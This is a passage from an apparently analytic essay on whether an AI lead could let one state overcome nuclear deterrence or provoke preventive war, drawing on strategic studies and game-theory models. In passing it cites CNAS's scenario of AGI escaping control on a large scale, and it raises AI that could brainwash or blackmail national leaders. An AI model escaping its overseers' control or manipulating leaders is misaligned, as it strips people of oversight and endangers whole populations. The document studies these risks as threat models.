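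The philosopher David Thorstad disagrees. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025) argues that predictions of this kind rest on growth assumptions that their defenders have not adequately supported. Thorstad's reasons are that good ideas become harder to find, one slow step can hold up a process whose other steps have become fast, and physical limits eventually end exponential trends. Rendall and colleagues, who take an intelligence explosion seriously, list the paper among what may be the strongest arguments against one. In Davidson's model, ideas becoming harder to find corresponds to a large β. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic, which counts somewhat against a large β for the near future.

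Some sceptics point out that chess programs have improved at only a steady rate on the Elo scale, which ranks players. Ord shows that the same programs have improved exponentially on a more basic measure of strength, based on the odds of winning. Elo is the logarithm of that measure.

Ord has a different reason to doubt the most explosive forecasts. Each round of improvement takes time, which Ord calls the generation time, and progress can approach infinity within a finite time only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. In an example the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave in 1985, computing speed doubles in two years, and AI then takes over the work of improving the computers. The next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if no round can take less than three months, the doubling time stops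 shrinking at the fourth doubling, and speed then doubles every three months, eight times as often as at the start.

An AI system can already redesign the software tools around it in seconds, but developing better training methods takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making equipment could take decades. Ord therefore expects a period of rising growth rates, followed by fast but steady exponential growth and eventually a plateau. The lead could still be very large, because six months of progress at eight times the ordinary pace would equal four years at the ordinary pace.

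A plateau would also limit how long the lead lasted. If the leader got as far as current methods allow, a laggard six months behind would reach the same point six months later, and the gap would disappear. Acceleration thus makes a lead larger without making it last longer. To keep its advantage, the leader would have to use those months to stop the laggard from following, or reach a higher plateau, for instance with better chips or training data.

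METR's evidence cannot settle the dispute. Ord shows that no measurement over a limited range can prove or rule out an explosion, because growth may speed up or slow down outside that range. Measurements of AI capability are also too rough to distinguish borderline cases. Experts are also divided. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey in which the median researcher did not expect an intelligence explosion but gave the idea substantial credence.

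### How a laggard could close the gap

China's main handicap is chips. GPUs are the chips that train and run most AI models. According to *The AI Balance of Power*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's GPU cluster performance in May 2025 and China had 15 per cent.

Tadepalli's formula shows roughly how much such a difference could slow a laggard. A laggard with a fifth of the leader's computing power for experiments but the same research labour would progress at about half the leader's speed, because 0.2<sup>0.45</sup> is 0.48. If AI did all the research, the laggard would also have only a fifth of the labour, since AI researchers run on chips too, and it would progress at a fifth of the leader's speed.

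This assumes each side makes all its own discoveries. A laggard can also read the leader's publications, hire its staff and study its products. It may avoid the leader's mistakes and can use its limited computing power on methods it already knows will work.

The laggard can also steal the leader's models. If its spies obtain every new model within a month, it is never more than a month behind in software, although if progress is ten times faster than usual, that month is equivalent to ten months at the ordinary pace. Rendall and colleagues cite writers who expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, recommends that the United States prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI technology if China gets it first. But the laggard would still need chips to run a stolen model. With a fifth of the leader's computing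 power, it could run about a fifth as many copies, so the leader would keep an advantage in any task that can be divided among millions of copies.

The present American lead is hard to measure precisely. Public comparisons may understate it, because the leading American laboratories have stronger models that they have not released. The lead may also matter less than these comparisons suggest, since a single new release can change the ranking.

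CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the guiding goal it is in Silicon Valley, and might never become one. Rendall and colleagues likewise think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. A country that did not try to automate AI research could fall behind much faster than one trying to keep up. But its government might not be alarmed if it judged success by how widely the country's factories and offices used AI.

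### From better models to national power

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects. If China pulled ahead, he warns, it could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop but objects that producing drones takes more than a model with a high benchmark score. Someone also has to obtain the minerals, make the components, build the factories and train the units. The United States might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while China uses AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals.

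Bauschard therefore asks what a lead would let one side do to the other. A country would gain a serious advantage from AI that could attack an enemy's weapons and infrastructure in ways the enemy could neither detect nor counter, but very little from a slightly better model that its rival matched a month later.

CNAS supposes that AGI exists or is imminent, and considers five ways it could change the balance between the United States and China. AGI could increase economic growth and productive capacity, give a country more influence over the global information environment, and provide new military capabilities. It could also escape control on a large scale, or have political effects at home and abroad.

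AGI would not automatically make the United States or China more powerful. It would have to do valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, which CNAS thinks could sometimes prove unworkable. The United States might invent better industrial methods, but China might put them to use sooner because of its large manufacturing base. AGI might help a government persuade foreign audiences, but they could also grow suspicious of everything that government published.

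The last two effects could weaken the leader. If it lost control of its AI, the damage might fall on its own territory first, although its rivals could suffer too. Rapid automation could also divide a society by putting many people out of work, and CNAS recommends programmes to cushion such effects in the United States. A laggard that expected the leader to have these troubles would have less reason to attack, unless it feared they would spread.

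CNAS describes four phases: both countries pursue AGI, one is about to achieve it, one has it alone, and both have it. The laggard fears the third phase, when only its rival has AGI. If that phase is short, or if the leader needs most of it to put AGI to use, the leader may gain little before the laggard catches up. CNAS also warns that the phases could blur, because AGI might arrive gradually and without a clear sign.

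The time it takes to build things also limits how much a military lead can grow through faster research. Suppose AI can design a new drone in a week, but each country needs two years to build the factory. A country six months behind in design will field the same drone six months after the leader, however fast the research is. The leader might have much better designs by then, but it would have to build or refit factories before it could use them. AI-controlled robots might eventually speed up construction too.

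Cyberattacks don't require new factories, so a lead in AI models could become usable power sooner in cyber conflict than in most other fields. In the meantime, a nuclear-armed rival could still threaten to retaliate with the weapons it already has.

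## Whether an AI lead could overcome nuclear deterrence

A country that is behind in AI but can still destroy the leader's cities has much less to fear from the leader's AI, so the case for striking first depends on whether the leader could escape retaliation. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* traces the usual term for such a lead, "decisive strategic advantage", to *Superintelligence* (2014) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

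There are three ways to gain such an advantage over a nuclear power. The leader could destroy the rival's nuclear weapons before the rival used them, which strategists call a disarming attack or a "splendid first strike". It could build defences that stopped almost every missile. Or it could disable the command system that would order a launch, or manipulate the people who would give the order. A combination might also work, because the defences would have fewer missiles to stop if an attack had already destroyed most of them.

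### The case that superintelligence would be enough

Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with that of nuclear weapons. Oscar Delaney, writing as OscarD (2025) in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, thinks that if only one country had superintelligence, it would more likely than not gain a decisive strategic advantage. It might outgrow the rest of the world, invent "wonder weapons" or undermine its rivals' second-strike capability.

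Delaney credits essentially the same argument to the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. They propose that rivals deter a bid for dominance by threatening to sabotage it. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* cites their view that superintelligence could create a temporary opportunity for a disarming strike.

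Delaney's estimate is a personal judgement, not based on a model of how any of these routes would work. Some routes would also help more than others against a nuclear power, since economic growth alone does not stop a missile. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, goes further, claiming that AGI invalidates the logic of mutual assured destruction, the condition in which a nuclear attack by either side would ruin both. But it assumes that the winner of the race would be supreme, which is the point in dispute.

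According to American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk*, two prominent scholars predicted the end of mutual assured destruction in 2006, well before the current advances in AI, and renewed the warning 17 years later.

### Finding and destroying every weapon

Fearon answers such predictions in "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution" (2025), a chapter in Kreps and colleagues. He uses "nuclear revolution" to mean that a state can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, and that no reliable defence exists against a state with a secure second strike. He expects both to remain true even if one side has superintelligence.

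A disarming attack would have to destroy submarines, truck-mounted missiles, bombers, silos and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same moment. Thousands of sensors, missiles, programs and people would have to work as planned. The attacker could test many parts of the operation but never the whole. Fearon doubts that AI could reliably estimate the probability of success, because there are no data from anything similar. AI might improve simulations of the attack, but it would be very hard to tell whether they had become more accurate.

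If an attacker has to destroy 200 separate targets to prevent retaliation and has a 99 per cent chance with each, its chance of destroying them all is 0.99<sup>200</sup>, or about 13 per cent, assuming that failures are independent. With a 99.9 per cent chance for each target, the overall chance rises to 82 per cent, which still leaves nearly one chance in five of retaliation. In practice the failures would not be independent. A single flaw in shared software could make hundreds of shots fail, and the attacker might discover it only during the war.

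Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, reached a similar conclusion in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 and explained it in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. Submarines are the hardest targets. Seawater blocks radar, the search area covers tens of millions of square miles, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. AI might help find them by combining sonar, magnetic readings, and satellite images of the faint wakes they leave on the surface. But the defender could jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one could be disastrous.

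Winter-Levy cites an estimate by Tom Stefanick that missile submarines will remain dependable for at least 20 years. AI could shorten that period by speeding up research. If it made research ten times faster, 20 years of ordinary progress would take two, although the leading country would still have to build submarine-detecting sensors and place them across the oceans.

Truck-mounted missiles are easier to find, and AI is well suited to searching satellite images for them. The area an attacker must cover depends on the time between the last sighting and the arrival of a warhead. A truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour over open country could be anywhere in a circle of about 2,800 square kilometres after 30 minutes, but only about 310 square kilometres after ten. An attacker whose surveillance shortened that time would need far fewer warheads. The defender can respond by driving the trucks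 faster, since doubling the speed quadruples the area, or by hiding them in tunnels and under netting.

Fearon adds that a defender can randomize its choices. If a commander decides by coin toss where to send a launcher, no AI can predict the destination, because the information does not exist before the toss. But a satellite may still see the launcher once it moves, so the defender also needs concealment and decoys.

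### Whether better computers could lift the fog

Edward Geist of RAND gives a more general reason to doubt that an AI lead could overcome nuclear deterrence. A disarming attack requires sensor fusion, which means combining reports from many kinds of sensor into one accurate picture. Lin (2025) explains the argument in a review of Geist's *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*.

Sensors fail and enemies plant false information, so an attacker needs a method for deciding which reports to ignore. If the method is wrong, more data may not correct it, because the new data may be just as unreliable.

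The other part comes from computational complexity, the study of how much computing a problem requires as it gets bigger. Suppose sensors detect 100 objects, each of which may be a launcher or a decoy. There are 2<sup>100</sup> possible combinations, about 1 followed by 30 zeros, and each further object doubles the number. More sensor reports can rule out some combinations, but they also give the computer more evidence to check each combination against. Geist argues that the computing required can grow faster than anyone can supply it, so that even an extremely powerful computer would not finish in time.

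This result applies to the worst case. Lin points out that ordinary cases may be much easier and that approximate answers often take far less computing. An approximate answer may be good enough for a conventional battle, but it is of little use to an attacker who must destroy every submarine. An attacker with enough warheads, however, could strike all 100 objects without knowing which were decoys. Complexity theory therefore does not rule out a disarming attack, and Winter-Levy is unsure about going as far as Geist does.

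AI can also help the side that is hiding. In another review of the book, Karadeniz (2025) singles out Geist's idea of "fog-of-war machines", AI systems that make deception more effective. Lin stresses that the defender also has an advantage because it knows its own forces and can test its countermeasures against simulated attacks, while the attacker has to plan without knowing them.

### Stopping the missiles that survive

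A missile defence has under 30 minutes to detect a launch and destroy warheads travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, puts the present American system at 44 interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of a hit. If the United States fired four at each incoming missile, it would have a 96 per cent chance of stopping each one. But it could engage only 11 missiles this way, and would have about a 63 per cent chance of stopping all 11.

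Cheap decoys make the problem worse because interceptors that meet warheads in space have trouble telling the two apart. Interceptors based in orbit could attack a missile while its engines were still burning, before it released any decoys. But these interceptors would keep moving, so only a few would be close enough to a launch site at any moment. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* gives a figure of more than 1,600 orbiting interceptors to reliably stop one North Korean Hwasong-18 missile.

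Pimpale thinks AI could cut costs enough for a superpower to afford about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. If each missile requires 1,600 interceptors in orbit, that fleet could stop about 60 missiles launched together from the same region, and fewer if the missiles had faster engines. It could not stop a full Russian attack, but it might be enough after a disarming strike had destroyed most of the arsenal.

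The laggard also has other ways to deliver a nuclear weapon. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can cross an ocean by itself. Fearon mentions hypersonic missiles that change course unpredictably, and small nuclear devices that agents could smuggle into the leader's country, as smugglers already do with drugs. The leader would need defences against all of these, because the laggard could choose whichever it thought the leader was least able to stop.

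### Disabling the command system or its leaders

A cyberattack on a rival's nuclear command system could remove the need to find its submarines. Winter-Levy and Lalwani consider this the most uncertain part of the subject, because the networks are secret and AI is already good at finding flaws in software. Fearon proposes disconnecting critical systems from outside networks (air-gapping) and protecting the remaining radio links with codes printed on paper.

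An attacker could not test its malware on the real network without appearing to start a war, so it would have to rely on a model of a system it only partly understood. The attack might also work only temporarily, and some states have arranged for retaliation without orders from the capital. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to trigger retaliation if its leadership was gone. A cyberattack is therefore more likely to delay a rival's retaliation by minutes or hours than to disarm the rival.

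Fearon concedes he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders. He thinks nuclear weapons might not be among the five worst problems in a world with such an AI. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* takes persuasion more seriously and suggests that leaders with their own trustworthy AI advisers could resist it. China could supply its own leaders with such advisers, but a nuclear state without advanced AI might have to get them from the country it feared.

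### If the leader has years of accelerated progress

Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, makes the strongest case against Fearon. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that disarming attacks have been out of reach because they cost too much, and that AI could change this by the mid-2030s.

The argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of a weapon with the price of defeating it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defence will lose a spending race. If AI reduces the price of the interceptor to $100,000 while the rival still pays $1 million for a missile, the defence will win.

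By Pimpale's own figures, a tenfold saving would be hard to achieve. At the space companies Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research accounts for 28 to 48 per cent of spending and administration for 21 or 22 per cent. Production and launch services make up the remaining 31 to 51 per cent. If AI did all the research and administration for nothing, costs would fall only by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold saving, production costs would also have to fall by about 70 to 80 per cent. Some of that is plausible, because suppliers include their own research in the price of parts. A device that helps orient a satellite can cost over $100,000, although its components may cost only a few thousand.

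Decoys could also restore the balance. If the laggard added ten convincing decoys at $20,000 each to its $1 million missile, it would spend $1.2 million. The leader would need 11 of the cheaper interceptors, costing $1.1 million. It would gain a clear advantage only if its AI could also distinguish the decoys from the warhead.

Time is a bigger obstacle for the leader. Pimpale estimates that it would take two to five years to turn a sufficient AI lead into the ability to disarm a rival. If the laggard is six months behind, then for at least the last 18 months of that period it will have AI comparable to what the leader started with, and can use it to design countermeasures. Pimpale replies that the side with better AI would adapt faster at every stage. That advantage matters more if the gap keeps growing, as it might if the laggard has far fewer chips. Even so, the laggard only has to make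 the leader uncertain that a strike would disarm it, and nets, tunnels and decoys do not require advanced AI.

Winter-Levy compares how quickly AI progress turns into a military advantage with how quickly threatened states adapt. When adaptation is slower, a "window of vulnerability" opens. One such window opened from the 1960s to the 1980s, when the American navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic. Moscow was slow to respond, but the United States never came close to finding every weapon.

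A window of vulnerability would be most dangerous if the lagging state could not see it. Other states would notice thousands of new interceptors in orbit, but they might not notice that American AI had become much better at analysing satellite images the country already collected. Because the United States already has accurate missiles, better analysis alone might bring it closer to being able to disarm a country with a small arsenal, without years of construction.

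Pimpale considers a surprise attack in peacetime the most feasible form of disarming strike. Russia and China normally keep their mobile launchers in garrisons, so only a handful of their submarines would be in unknown positions. Missiles from the attacker's submarines near the coast could arrive in under ten minutes, while leaders would need 15 or more to assess the warning and order a response. Fearon's argument is weakest for this scenario because many of his countermeasures work only if the defender has adopted them before the attack.

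The leading state would still need to trust its own system. Lalwani asks whether an American president would believe an AI that gave the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty, and would risk the country by acting on it. A rapid takeoff could make a disarming attack much more likely to succeed without making a cautious government confident enough to try it.

Some governments would need less confidence of success than others before attacking. Pimpale argues that very accurate missiles could carry small warheads and reduce deaths in the target country from tens of millions to tens of thousands, which might weaken the taboo against using nuclear weapons. In a discussion below *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, its author suggests that an authoritarian state might be more willing than a democracy to accept losses for long-term security.

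### Domination without conquest

Fearon mainly argues that AI will not let one state invade another that has a secure nuclear arsenal, or force it to give up its vital interests. North Korea's arsenal has protected it from coercion as well as invasion. The United States has been unable to make North Korea end its nuclear programme, even though it has thousands more warheads and its economy and South Korea's together are about a thousand times the size of North Korea's.

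Fearon compares wars before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, in which the outcome depends on size, strength and skill. A serious crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which the bids are risks of nuclear war. A state that is losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid. The side that cares more about what is at stake may therefore prevail over a much stronger one.

Nuclear deterrence protects a state's survival better than its influence, because a threat to risk nuclear war over an export rule or a distant ally is hard to believe. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes how a state leading in AI could exploit that with a series of small demands, none of them worth a nuclear war. The leading state could build an overwhelming conventional force around Taiwan, sabotage a rival's industry in ways it could deny, and use propaganda to persuade the rival's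 elite that resistance was hopeless. But nobody knows in advance which demand will provoke a violent response, and even a small one might.

The leader could also outgrow its rivals. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* cites the Soviet Union, which collapsed partly under the economic strain of the arms race although nobody had defeated its forces. According to the essay, China would probably keep its deterrent because it has its own AI industry. Russia has many warheads but almost no ability to compete in AI, so it might slowly lose everything except its arsenal. Smaller nuclear powers would be even more vulnerable. On this view, nuclear weapons mostly give a state time, which is useful only if the state can develop or obtain advanced AI.

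Winter-Levy doubts that technological superiority turns so easily into political control, citing the American defeats in Vietnam and Afghanistan. In both countries, however, the United States was trying to determine who governed, which is harder than leaving a rival behind economically. North Korea's history suggests that a country can be very poor and still refuse to obey.

The argument that nuclear weapons protect a laggard does not rule out economic domination, but that threat gives the laggard less reason to attack at once. A slow loss of influence has no obvious deadline, and it leaves time to negotiate while the laggard still has its weapons. The motive to attack may remain, since Krainin showed that a slow shift in power can also lead to war if it continues for long enough. But going to war over economic decline would make little sense if it brought nuclear retaliation.

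### Secure arsenals and partly eroded ones

If nuclear arsenals stay secure, the lagging state has much less reason to start a preventive war, because it can still defend its vital interests after the leader has AGI. Fearon concludes that governments have less reason than they often suppose to take extreme measures out of fear that a rival will get AGI first.

A partial loss of security is harder to assess, because nuclear specialists disagree about whether it would matter if the United States could destroy 90 per cent of a rival's weapons. Many academics think it would not, because the remaining 10 per cent could still devastate the United States. But American policy has long rested on damage limitation, the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20.

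The auction can show why the difference might matter. Suppose the laggard values its independence at 50 and would lose 100 in a nuclear war, so it will accept up to a 50 per cent risk of war rather than submit. The leader values control over the laggard at only 10 and would also lose 100, so it will back down once the risk passes 10 per cent. If better tracking and missile defence reduce the leader's loss to 20, it will also accept up to a 50 per cent risk, even though it still cannot disarm the laggard. Both might then hold out much longer, and a crisis that would have ended early could become a nuclear war.

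Fearon considers a premeditated disarming attack unlikely, even if AI makes one more likely to succeed. He worries more about reciprocal fear in a crisis. A state that is behind in AI and expects to lose most of its weapons in an attack has a reason to use them early. The leading state knows this, so it has a reason to attack even earlier, even if neither government wanted a war at the start.

Efforts to restore security can add to the danger. Winter-Levy warns that faster-moving launchers would have more accidents, and that a government worried about its communications might let junior officers decide to fire. A state could also rely more on launch on warning, which means firing before the enemy's first warhead lands. False alarms have already occurred, and a shorter flight time leaves fewer minutes to recognise one. Geist likewise argues in *Deterrence under uncertainty* that AI could greatly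 affect strategic stability even if retaliatory forces remain safe.

Pimpale expects governments to enlarge their arsenals and shorten their decision times as soon as they believe that AI may weaken their deterrent, which could be long before anyone was able to carry out a disarming attack. Some might also consider attacking the leading country's AI programme, which Pimpale thinks would work only if they acted before the lead became too large. A lagging country could instead keep more submarines at sea and move its launchers out of their garrisons. That would cost far less than a war and make a surprise attack much harder, but in a crisis the leading country might think it was preparing to fire.

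## Which state would strike, when, and on what information

A state that is behind in AI might attack the leader before its breakthrough to prevent it, while the leader might attack after its breakthrough to keep a monopoly that its rival was about to end. Both attacks would be preventive. In a crisis, either state might also attack pre-emptively because it expected the other to attack within days or hours.

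A laggard deciding whether to strike has to forecast what its rival's AI will soon be able to do, while a leader has to judge how far behind its rival is. In a crisis, each also has to guess what the other intends. China and the United States could switch roles. One American analyst has advised Washington to consider striking Chinese data centres if a surprise breakthrough brought China close to AGI.

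### The conditions for a preventive attack

In *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, which RAND later published, Burdette and Demelash begin with preventive war in general. They argue that a state is most likely to attack when it expects a large shift in power to expose it to a hostile rival and thinks force would stop the shift at an acceptable cost. Clark (2025), in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 430*, lists the study's four variables: the kind of shift the state expects, how well each way of preventing it would work, what each would cost, and how inevitable conflict with the rival seems. Conflict here includes excessive demands from a stronger rival as well as war.

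To illustrate how these variables combine, suppose a government would lose 20 units by attacking and 50 by living under a dominant rival. Let s be the chance that the shift will happen, h the chance that the rival would then exploit it, and e the chance that an attack would stop it. Attacking reduces the government's expected loss by s × h × e × 50, so it is worthwhile only if that figure is above 20. If the government puts each chance at 70 per cent, the figure is about 17 and it holds back, but at 80 per cent the figure rises to about 26 and it attacks.

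Because the three chances multiply, moderate doubt about each one is enough to make an attack a bad bet. This may help explain why Burdette and Demelash consider war unlikely in absolute terms. They think the danger is greatest when leaders expect AGI to produce explosive economic growth and a decisive military edge, and expect the change to come quickly and give the first country a lasting advantage. Such leaders might gamble on force if they also believed they could avoid a general war.

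Clark concludes from the study that telling governments how powerful AI may become could add to the risk of an attack, because governments that believe in powerful AI are more likely to attack. But keeping them ignorant is also dangerous, because a government that learned of the shift late would have less time to find a peaceful response.

### Why the leader might be the one to attack

Burdette and Demelash find that an attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI is more likely than an attack to prevent one. This may seem surprising, since the laggard has more to lose. One possible reason comes from the ten-period model of preventive war.

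Suppose the leader has a 0.9 chance of winning a war during its monopoly and a 0.5 chance once its rival catches up. In that model, it would fight if its losses from fighting were below 8. A laggard whose chance was about to fall from 0.5 to 0.1 would fight only if its losses were below 4. The leader can accept twice the losses because it is much more likely to win.

These figures depend on the model's assumption that a state unwilling to fight later would get nothing later. If the two countries instead divided each later prize according to their strength, the break-even cost would be 3.5 for the leader and 3.1 for the laggard. The leader would still be slightly more willing to fight, but the difference is too small to support a confident prediction.

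The leader also has better information about the technology, because a country that has AGI can test it, while a laggard has to act on a forecast. The leader knows that AGI is possible, so it has good reason to expect its rival to succeed too. Its AI might also make sabotaging the rival's programme cheaper and more likely to succeed.

However, a leader that lost its monopoly would face an equal, which is less threatening than the domination the laggard fears. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union to keep its nuclear monopoly, which it lost in 1949. A country with AGI could also use it to improve its own defences, which would be less risky than war. The finding about monopolies is therefore best read as comparing two unlikely events.

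### When the leader's window would open

A leader that wanted to keep its monopoly would have to act before its rival could protect itself. The lag-attack-defence model, which two philosophers devised for conflict between AI agents, gives a simple condition for this. Lag time is how far the second agent is behind the first. Attack time is how long the first agent needs to plan and carry out an attack once it is capable enough, and defence time is how long the second needs to prepare once it reaches the same level. The attack comes in time if

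attack time < lag time + defence time.

The condition does not depend on how long AI takes to become this capable. In the model, that time is by assumption the same for both agents, so a slower takeoff delays the attack and the defence equally. It therefore helps the second agent only if it also shortens the lag or lets that agent start on its defences earlier.

The following cases apply the condition to two countries, with all times in months.

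| Lag | Attack time | Defence time | Lag plus defence | Leader's window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9 | 4 | 10 | Open for 1 month |
| 6 | 9 | 2 | 8 | Closed |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 6 | Open for 5 months |
| 6 | 24 | 12 | 18 | Closed |

If an attack takes nine months to prepare, the laggard can close the window by cutting its defence time from four months to two. But if an attack takes only one month, even an instant defence comes too late, because the laggard spends six months without the AI it needs to build that defence. A cyberattack on a rival's AI project might take about a month to prepare, while an attack on its nuclear arsenal would take much longer. Pimpale estimated that turning an AI lead into the ability to disarm a rival would take two to five years, and the table uses the lower figure.

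The state leading in AI might at some point be able to stop a rival's AI research but never be able to destroy the rival's nuclear weapons. It could then end the competition only by attacking a country that could still retaliate.

Governments would not know these times in advance. If the lag is six months, the defence takes three, and the attack time is equally likely to be anything up to two years, the chance that the window opens is 9/24, or about 38 per cent. With a lag of twelve months, it rises to about 63 per cent.

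The laggard could also attack. If it waited until its own AI had caught up, it would succeed only if its lag plus its attack time were shorter than the leader's defence time. If the lag were six months and the attack time nine, the leader would have to remain unprepared for more than 15 months. To stop the leader, the laggard would therefore probably have to use weapons it already had, early on, when the evidence of a breakthrough was weakest.

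The model's agents attack as soon as they can and defend themselves only after their own takeoff. Governments are usually more cautious, and nuclear powers already have defences that do not depend on advanced AI. The condition can show when an attack might work, but not whether a government would want to attack.

### When a state can choose whether to arm

The basic model of preventive war takes the shift in power as given. But a government can decide whether to pursue AGI, and its rivals may be able to influence that decision. *Known Unknowns* (Alex Debs and Nuno Monteiro, 2014) shows that much then depends on whether rivals can see what the rising state is doing.

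If the rival can see the effort and would rather fight than accept the result, the rising state knows that investing will bring an attack. It therefore does not invest, and neither the war nor the shift in power happens. If the rising state can hide its effort, it may hope to surprise its rival with a finished capability. The rival knows this and may attack on suspicion alone.

In a simple game of this kind, state A secretly decides whether to run a project. A loses 5 by running it and gains 20 if nobody stops it. State B can attack, which always ends the project but loses B 20, or wait and lose 50 if the project exists. B would not attack if it were sure that A had no project, but A would then want to start one. If B were sure that the project existed, it would attack, and A would have done better not to start.

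Both states therefore have to be unpredictable. In equilibrium, A runs the project 40 per cent of the time, so B's expected loss from waiting is 0.4 × 50 = 20, the same as its loss from attacking. B attacks 75 per cent of the time, which leaves A with a 25 per cent chance of gaining 20. A's expected gain is therefore 5, equal to what it spends on the project.

War results in three cases out of four. In 45 per cent of all cases, B attacks a country that has no project. Reducing B's losses from an attack does not prevent such mistakes. If those losses were only 10, A would run the project 20 per cent of the time, and four out of five attacks would hit a country that had no project. Debs and Monteiro similarly conclude that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely states are to start them against countries that are not arming. Their main example is the American invasion of Iraq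 in 2003.

Real governments have intelligence services, but these make mistakes. Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder*, study a country that must use imperfect intelligence to decide whether to attack. Suppose B's service raises an alarm in 90 per cent of cases where a project exists and in 10 per cent of cases where it doesn't. If B initially thought a project was 10 per cent likely, an alarm raises the probability only to 50 per cent, because false alarms are as common as true ones.

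Suppose B would lose 20 by attacking, and 50 by waiting if the threat is real. It attacks only if the probability of a real threat is above 40 per cent. A single alarm puts that probability at 50 per cent, so B attacks and is wrong half the time. If the risk of nuclear retaliation raised the loss from attacking to 40, B would need a probability above 80 per cent and would wait for more evidence. A second alarm from an independent source would raise the probability to 90 per cent.

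Waiting has risks too. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models a hidden nuclear weapons programme that advances while a rival state tries to estimate its progress. The rival can tolerate the programme when it seems far from success, but has a stronger reason to attack when success seems close.

With the same values of 20 and 50, suppose the programme has a 3 per cent chance each month of failing on its own. Waiting another month is then worthwhile if the monthly chance of a breakthrough is below 2 per cent. A nuclear programme might stay below that level for years. Recursive self-improvement could push an AI programme from well below it to well above it in a few months, leaving little time to check the evidence or negotiate.

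AI also fits poorly with the idea of a decision to arm. American companies automate their research to make money, and they openly describe much of this work. A foreign government that saw AI writing a company's code would learn little about what the American government intended to do with the result. A threat could deter self-improvement only if the target knew which step would bring an attack, and even the target might not recognise that step.

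### What rivals could see inside a data centre

A foreign government could count data centres in satellite images, estimate how much electricity they use, and follow shipments of chips. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a project to build superintelligence would probably be too large to keep secret. But knowing that a large project exists does not show how fast it is progressing. A data centre could use the same amount of power whether its chips were answering customers' questions or running thousands of automated researchers.

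A rival would need records from inside the company to tell the difference. The most useful ones would show how the company divided its computing power between customers and experiments, how much research its AI did without help, and how its unreleased models performed. Spies might obtain some of these, even evidence that the company had withheld from the public.

The records would still be hard to interpret. Even METR, working inside Anthropic with its cooperation, could only estimate the speed-up within a wide range. An intelligence service would probably have only fragments, some of which the other side might have planted.

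Mazarr (2026), in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that intelligence about a rival's AI would be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold for attacking. A nuclear test is a distinct event that other countries can detect from far away, but AI research has no equivalent because more capable systems take over the work gradually.

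Anthropic's experience suggests that even a written threshold may not help much. The company relied on its expectations of future models when it judged that it had met its threshold for dramatic acceleration. The people deciding had full access to the data and a number to look for in the policy, but they still had to make a judgement about the future. A foreign government would have to make a similar judgement with less data and more reason to assume the worst.

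Delayed information makes any threshold for attack less useful. Suppose a government plans to attack when AI has made its rival's research five times faster. If the research is now twice as fast as it was without AI, and its speed doubles every four months, it will reach the threshold in a little over five months. But if the government's information is four months old, research will already be ten times faster when its analysts report a fivefold speed-up. If their estimates can also be off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, that report could come more than two months earlier or later.

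If a government set its threshold for striking low enough to allow for these delays, ordinary commercial progress might cross it. The government would then risk starting a war over a speed-up that was about to level off.

### Whether ambiguity or speed is more dangerous

Two contributors to Kreps and colleagues draw opposite conclusions from this uncertainty. The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period before AGI in which states are unsure of one another's capabilities and intentions. States have ways to manage that risk, but a longer period gives them more chances to miscalculate. She therefore argues that a faster and more transparent race could make war less likely by giving both sides consistent expectations. AGI might also improve prediction and reduce misunderstandings.

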